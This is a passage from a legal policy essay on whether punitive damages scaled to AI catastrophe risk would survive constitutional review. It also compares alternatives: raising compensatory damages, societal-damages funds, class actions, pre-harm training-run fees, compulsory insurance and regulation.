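Without the federal limit, state law could still restrict the award. Florida's cap would hold the patients to $300 million. Even before the Supreme Court developed its guideposts, Pennsylvania judges could reduce a punitive award that shocked the court's conscience given the defendant's act, the harm and the defendant's wealth. An $81 billion award for $100 million of injuries might well do that.

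Reform could also make the limit stricter. McMichael and Viscusi point out that under the only deterrence theory the Court has recognised, punitive damages should have no cap. They conclude that the justices have in effect put predictability first, and propose a fixed limit of 3 to 1, which would again give the patients $300 million. They make an exception for deaths and injuries, where the value of a statistical life would guide the total payment. Even if a court valued every patient's injury at $10 million, as highly as a death, the total would be $10 billion, about an eighth of the award under Weil's formula.

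### What a cut does to deterrence

Developers can respond to a ruling they expect before a court issues it. Weil writes that "the expectation of liability, not the actual damage awards," must shape their decisions. He is arguing for legislation, but the point applies equally to an expected reduction. A developer confident that a court will cut the award to a 9 to 1 ratio will plan for $900 million in punitive damages, however large the jury's verdict might be.

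The drop from $81 billion to $900 million understates the loss of deterrence. The table shows what the developer in the worked example would owe if it made extinction less likely but still injured the same 1,000 patients.

| What the court allows | Current risk | Extinction risk halved | Extinction risk eliminated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weil's full formula | $81 billion | $41 billion | $1 billion |
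| 9 to 1 | $900 million | $900 million | $900 million |
| 1 to 1 | $100 million | $100 million | $100 million |

Under the full formula, halving the risk of extinction saves the developer $40 billion. Once the developer expects a court to cut punitive damages to nine times compensatory damages, even eliminating that risk saves it nothing, because the smaller catastrophe alone would justify an award above that limit.

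The reduced award gives the developer an incentive to prevent patients' injuries. At a 9-to-1 ratio, each injury the developer prevents saves it $100,000 in compensation and $900,000 in punitive damages. Weil designed his formula to avoid that incentive, although the public still benefits if the same precautions also make the catastrophe less likely.

Courts could restore some of the incentive to prevent a catastrophe by weighing blame. A court might allow only a 1-to-1 ratio of punitive to compensatory damages against a developer that had worked hard to reduce the risk of extinction, which would save the developer $800 million compared with a 9-to-1 ratio. That saving is only 2 percent of the $40 billion in expected harm that halving the risk would prevent.

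A developer may also be unsure that judges will cut the award. Suppose it sees a 10 percent chance that the full $81 billion will survive and a 90 percent chance of a cut to $900 million. Its expected punitive damages are about $8.9 billion, and halving the risk of extinction would lower them by about $4 billion. This supports Weil's view that one favourable state could make a difference.

The same figures illustrate Trout's worry about lawyers. If a better legal team cut the chance of the full award surviving from 10 percent to 5 percent, the developer would also save about $4 billion. Even an expensive appeal costs far less than that, but nobody knows what it would cost to halve the risk of extinction, or how to prove that a company had done it.

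A small chance of a huge award also has less effect on a company that could never pay it. A developer with $5 billion in assets would be bankrupt whether it owed $41 billion or $81 billion, so halving the risk would not improve its position if the court upheld the full award.

Insurance premiums would probably reflect the reduced award too. At a ratio of 9 to 1, compensation and punitive damages together come to $1 billion, well within the $10 billion that Weil believes liability policies can cover. In states that allow companies to insure against punitive damages, an insurer that expected a court to reduce the award would base its premium on the chance that patients would be injured. It would have little reason to charge more for a system more likely to cause extinction.

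Most disputes might never reach an appeals court. According to the RAND primer's key findings, as reprinted by barnoldlaw, developers and their insurers will often have strong financial reasons to settle before a verdict. Viscusi found that parties settled many blockbuster awards without an appeal. If both sides were certain that a court would cut the award to a 9-to-1 ratio, the patients could expect at most $1 billion from a trial, and the developer would have little reason to offer more, except to save legal costs and avoid publicity. A developer that feared becoming the test case might pay extra. But a settlement would keep the first catastrophe-scaled award away from appellate judges, so the next developer would still have to guess how they would rule.

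## How could the award be redesigned to pass review?

Courts would probably cut an $81 billion punitive award to $900 million or less, so those who want developers to pay for catastrophe risk have reason to consider alternatives. These include raising the compensatory damages against which courts measure the award, paying part of the award to society, bringing more of the endangered people into the lawsuit, and charging the developer before anyone is hurt.

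### Raising the compensation

Courts apply the guideposts only to punitive damages, and a larger compensatory award lowers the ratio of punitive to compensatory damages. Weil's proposal would raise compensatory awards by counting what a life was worth to the person who lost it. At present, a family can usually recover only for its own losses, such as the income a dead relative would have earned. Weil told Filan that this is a "weird quirk of tort law" that lawmakers should fix for other reasons too.

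Suppose 100 of the 1,000 patients in the clinical trial die, and the other 900 suffer $100,000 of harm each. Under current law, the family of each patient who died might recover $2 million. If the state added the value of the life itself to the damages, each family might recover $10 million. The table keeps N, the expected cost of the two catastrophes, at $81 billion.

| Deaths | Compensation per death | Total compensation | Ratio for the full award | Punitive damages at 9 to 1 |
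|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | $100 million | 810 to 1 | $900 million |
| 100 | $2 million | $290 million | 279 to 1 | $2.6 billion |
| 100 | $10 million | $1.09 billion | 74 to 1 | $9.8 billion |
| 900 | $10 million | $9.01 billion | 9 to 1 | $81.1 billion |

The reform lowers the ratio substantially, but the full award reaches a single-digit ratio only if about nine in ten patients die. Part of the reduction also depends on valuing deaths differently in court and in N. A state that values a death in court at $2 million might use the same figure for the lives in N, which would make N $16.2 billion and the ratio 56 to 1. Using $10 million in both places would raise the ratio to 74 to 1.

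If 100 patients died and each death counted for $10 million, a 9 to 1 limit would cap punitive damages at about $9.8 billion. The developer would then have some reason to reduce the risk of extinction, but it would have to cut that risk by about 89 percent before its punitive damages fell below the cap. A court might also treat $1.09 billion in compensation as substantial and allow only the same amount in punitive damages.

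The other constitutional objections would remain. Nearly all of N would still come from danger to people outside the lawsuit, and under *Philip Morris v. Williams* a jury may not punish a defendant directly for that danger. A state's decision to put a higher value on victims' lives also would not make a careful developer more blameworthy.

### Paying society instead of the plaintiff

Sharkey (2003) argues in *Punitive Damages as Societal Damages* that juries already use punitive damages to make companies pay for harm to people who never sued, and that the plaintiff then keeps money meant for everyone harmed. According to Truth on the Market's *'Punitive Damages as Societal Damages,' by Catherine M. Sharkey*, her solution is to separate "anti-social penalties," which would punish, from "societal damages," which would compensate for harms that ordinary damages miss.

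Suppose an insurer cheats thousands of customers and one of them sues. The jury would award that customer her own loss and a separate sum for the other customers. A fund would pay them, and if one of them sued later, the insurer would get credit for what it had already paid for that customer. When there are too many victims, or they are too hard to identify, Sharkey suggests that legislatures create specialised funds for particular kinds of wrong.

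Her model builds on split-recovery laws, which send part of a punitive award to the state or a public fund. Eight states had one in 2003. Alaska, Missouri and Utah took 50 percent, Oregon took 60 percent, and Georgia, Indiana and Iowa took 75 percent, while Illinois left the division to the trial judge. Most of these laws came out of the tort reform movement of the 1980s, whose supporters wanted to discourage punitive claims and end plaintiffs' windfalls. In 2002, Ohio's highest court split an award without a statute. It allowed a $30 million award against a health insurer that had cut off payments for a woman who died of cancer, but gave the plaintiff $10 million and sent most of the rest to a cancer research fund.

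Weil discusses having a legislature divert part of the punitive damages into an AI safety fund. This would answer the complaint that a patient with a $100,000 injury should not receive $81 million. It would not lower the ratio of punitive to compensatory damages, because the developer would still pay the same amount. Even if a court counted only what the patients kept, a 75 percent share for the fund would leave them with punitive damages of more than 200 times their compensatory damages.

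The fund would have to take about 99 percent to bring the patients' share down to a single-digit ratio. Each patient would then keep $810,000 of the $81 million the developer pays in punitive damages. Both sides would be better off settling beforehand for, say, $5 million, which would leave the fund with nothing. Sharkey lists such collusive settlements among the practical risks of her proposal.

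A safety fund also fits her theory badly, because she wants the award to compensate for "real and identifiable societal losses". The fund would spend the money on preventing future harm, which is a good use but not compensation.

### What *Williams* and the Excessive Fines Clause allow

Sharkey, writing four years before *Williams*, read *State Farm* as mainly a limit on punishing conduct in other states, which left a jury free to count harm throughout its own state. *Williams* bars a jury from punishing a defendant for harm to nonparties, wherever they live. Colby (2008) would still allow a non-punitive category of damages, but the *Williams* majority's concern about defending against absent victims applies to compensation as well.

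The idea of societal damages has survived *Williams*. *Punitive Damages Transformed into Societal Damages* (Sharkey, 2021) proposes remedial funds that legislatures, courts or settling parties could set up. Sharkey suggests that relabelling punitive damages as societal damages would greatly affect how judges review excessive awards and whether companies can insure against them.

Giving the state a share creates a separate problem under the Eighth Amendment's ban on excessive fines. In *Browning-Ferris*, the Supreme Court exempted private lawsuits in which the government has not prosecuted and has no right to any of the money. It left open whether the ban applies when the government takes a share. The Court did not settle that question in *Cooper Industries* either, although the state stood to receive 60 percent of the punitive damages.

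Lower courts have disagreed about split-recovery laws. Sharkey reports that a federal court in Georgia struck down Georgia's as an excessive fine in 1990, while Missouri's highest court upheld Missouri's in 2002. Iowa's highest court stressed that the state's share went into a separate fund for purposes such as legal aid, not into the general treasury. A legislature could set up an AI safety fund in the same way.

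Sharkey argues that societal damages would escape the Excessive Fines Clause because they repair harm instead of punishing it. That defence is weaker for Weil's award, whose whole purpose is deterrence. In a 1993 forfeiture case, the Supreme Court treated a payment as punishment if it could not be explained without deterrence or retribution, even if it also repaired harm. But applying the clause might not change the result much. Sharkey thinks it is unclear whether courts would review a fine differently from how they review a punitive award under the Due Process Clause.

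### Bringing more of the people at risk into the case

Under *Williams*, only potential harm to the plaintiffs counts. If all 8 billion people were plaintiffs, their potential harm would be $81 billion, and the ratio would be about 1 to 1 even after discounting for probability. A class action, in which a few people sue on behalf of everyone in a similar position, looks like a way to count the potential harm to more of those people.

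The main obstacle is that almost none of the people exposed to the risk have been hurt. Each person's share of the risk is worth about $10, and tort law does not usually let people sue over a danger that never harmed them. The Supreme Court held that most of the *TransUnion* class could not sue in federal court because they had no concrete injury. A person who never knew that a clinical-trial system might have caused a catastrophe would have an even weaker claim.

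State borders are another obstacle. Sharkey points out that courts had begun to reject nationwide class actions because one state's law should not govern everyone, which is much the same reason they reject punishment for conduct in other states. Even a class of all US residents would account for only about $3.4 billion of N, or 4 percent.

Very large classes have not protected very large awards. A Florida jury awarded $145 billion in punitive damages to a class of the state's current and former smokers, the largest such award in history when Sharkey wrote, but an appeals court struck it down in 2003. According to Public Citizen's *Sharkey Paper on Classwide Punitive Damages*, the conventional view is that these cases face the limits on both class actions and punitive damages. Sharkey replies that this view underrates the public purpose of punitive damages.

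She has also proposed an "*ex post*" class action. One plaintiff's case would go to trial first. If the plaintiff won, a second phase would deal with the other victims, who could opt out, and the defendant would have the usual protections of a class action. This would address much of the concern in *Williams* about absent victims, but it still requires victims, so it would suit a case about an AI system that had deceived patients in 50 hospitals much better than a case about one that had endangered the world.

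A state attorney general could sue on the public's behalf without finding an injured plaintiff. The court would then have no compensatory award to compare with the penalty. Because the state would represent the public, the suit would also avoid the *Williams* majority's objection to punishing a defendant for harm to nonparties. But the government would be prosecuting the case and keeping the money, so the Excessive Fines Clause would probably apply. Judges would ask whether the penalty was proportionate to the seriousness of the offence. That test would favour the state more than the ratio of punitive to compensatory damages, at least if the developer was reckless. The attorney general would still need a statute authorising a penalty in the billions, and a single state would have trouble justifying a penalty for danger to the rest of the world.

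### Charging a fee before any harm

Trout would avoid lawsuits over uninsurable risk. He proposes a mandatory government programme in which a developer pays a fee for each large training run and the government, in return, covers the developer's liability for disasters. The programme would apply above a threshold of "effective compute", which is computing power adjusted for algorithmic efficiency.

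The fee depends on a regular survey, perhaps yearly:

- A government agency chooses the disasters and estimates how much harm each would do.
- Experts estimate how likely each disaster is for a system of a given size. Most of them would be independent, but the developers would take part too, because they have private information.
- A scoring method called the Bayesian Truth Serum pays the experts. Each one gives an answer and predicts what the others will answer, and an answer earns more if it turns out to be more common than people predicted. In theory, honesty is then the best strategy for anyone who expects most of the others to be honest.
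- A developer has an obvious reason to understate the risk, so the agency could leave out its answers when calculating its own fee.

If the experts settled on the probabilities in the clinical-trial example, and the fee equalled the expected harm, the developer would owe the same $81 billion. But it would know the amount before it started training, so fair notice would no longer be a problem. A fee on every large training run also does not punish anyone, so a court would not have to judge how reprehensible the developer's conduct was or compare the fee with compensatory damages. A developer that could not afford the fee would have to build something safer or smaller.

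Trout's programme does not use the evidence that a near miss provides. Weil thinks a tax works well for carbon because every ton does the same damage. Two AI systems of the same size may carry very different risks, depending on how carefully their developers worked, so he wants to tax misalignment instead of AI in general. Trout similarly criticises the fees in the American nuclear programme, which depended on a plant's maximum power output and so gave operators no reason to take more care once the plant was designed. A fee based mainly on computing power could have the same defect unless the survey also covered each developer's precautions.

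Trout acknowledges in a footnote that the government's promise to pay is worth nothing after human extinction, so his fee for that risk is really a tax. He would spend part of the revenue on safety research, and would add more public money to a project the more developers had chosen to support it.

### Compulsory insurance

Weil also wants developers to carry more liability insurance as their systems' dangerous capabilities increase, and Harvard College's listing for his February 2026 talk still included this proposal. A developer that could not get an affordable policy could not release its system. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, he argues that this gives insurers, who are more cautious, a say in the decision, which matters if a company's leaders underrate the danger or expect few near misses.

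Insurance avoids the ratio problem as long as the policy covers only compensation, but the policy limit keeps the premium from reflecting the full risk. In the worked example, an insurer with a $10 billion limit would expect to pay only $1 million for the smaller catastrophe, a thousandth of that catastrophe's expected cost. The premium would also reflect almost none of the risk of extinction, because nobody would be left to make a claim.

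Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, accepts such a limit. He would make developers strictly liable for disasters and for events that could easily have become disasters, but cap what they owe, as American law does for nuclear power. He doubts that a cap much above $200 billion would make companies more careful, and thinks it would instead lead them to reduce their activity. He expects the benefit to come from supervision, as in the nuclear industry, where insurers send engineers to inspect plants. The industry's own safety institute once shared its unheeded warnings with a utility's board and the regulator, which led to the dismissal of two top executives.

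Insurance can also make companies less careful, because someone else pays for the damage. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, notes that insurers have sometimes underpriced risk to win customers or encouraged box-checking. He therefore recommends requiring insurance only for catastrophic risks. In his proposal, the requirement would encourage a single specialised insurer, ideally owned jointly by the developers, and bar developers from relying on their own subsidiaries for insurance. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks, although he says it did not fund the research.

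Weil rejects the nuclear model for AI. He argues that regulators can write rules for nuclear risks above the cap because engineers know how to make a reactor safe, but nobody knows how to do that for arbitrarily capable AI systems. He therefore wants developers to bear the largest risks themselves, which brings back the need for punitive damages because insurers cannot cover those risks.

### Regulation instead of a price

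Ramakrishnan concludes that no liability rule can deal adequately with harms large enough to bankrupt a developer. He also warns that a company that expects to lose everything in court may "gamble for resurrection", racing to build a more powerful system that could earn enough to save it, because it has little left to risk. A catastrophe-scaled award could create this danger, since a developer appealing an $81 billion verdict would be in that position.

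He suggests that legislatures could allow extra damages, for instance against a developer that hurt someone after failing to hire independent auditors or skipping a precaution that a comparable company used. These would be easier to defend than Weil's award because they depend on something the developer did wrong, though courts would still test a very large sum against the guideposts. Directors could also be personally liable after a catastrophe. But he doubts these changes would be enough, and wants the law to require developers to investigate and reduce their risks, with officials or independent experts checking their work before any harm occurs. In 2024 he argued in the *Wall Street Journal* that detailed regulation might be premature. He has changed his mind because "highly dangerous capabilities are now emerging."

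Regulation avoids the ratio because a regulator can order more testing or stop a release without calculating damages. But a developer that has met the rules gains nothing by reducing the risk further, while under liability it would still have a financial reason to do so. Weil's main objection is that regulators do not know which precautions would make a system safe. He told Filan that liability leaves developers, who have most of the expertise, to work that out.

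This is a good argument against detailed technical rules. It is weaker against Ramakrishnan's proposal, because an auditor can check whether a company has investigated a danger without knowing the solution. That proposal also does not depend on near misses happening first. But an auditor who finds a remaining one-in-a-million chance of extinction still has to decide whether to allow the release, and Weil doubts that a government can make that decision well.

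Weil has suggested to Filan that a licensing agency could set the amount of insurance a system needs, based on the worst harm it might do, and let insurers decide whether to cover the system. No insurer could write that policy for a system that might kill everyone. The agency would have to ban the system or accept a smaller policy, which would again leave the rest of the risk without a price.
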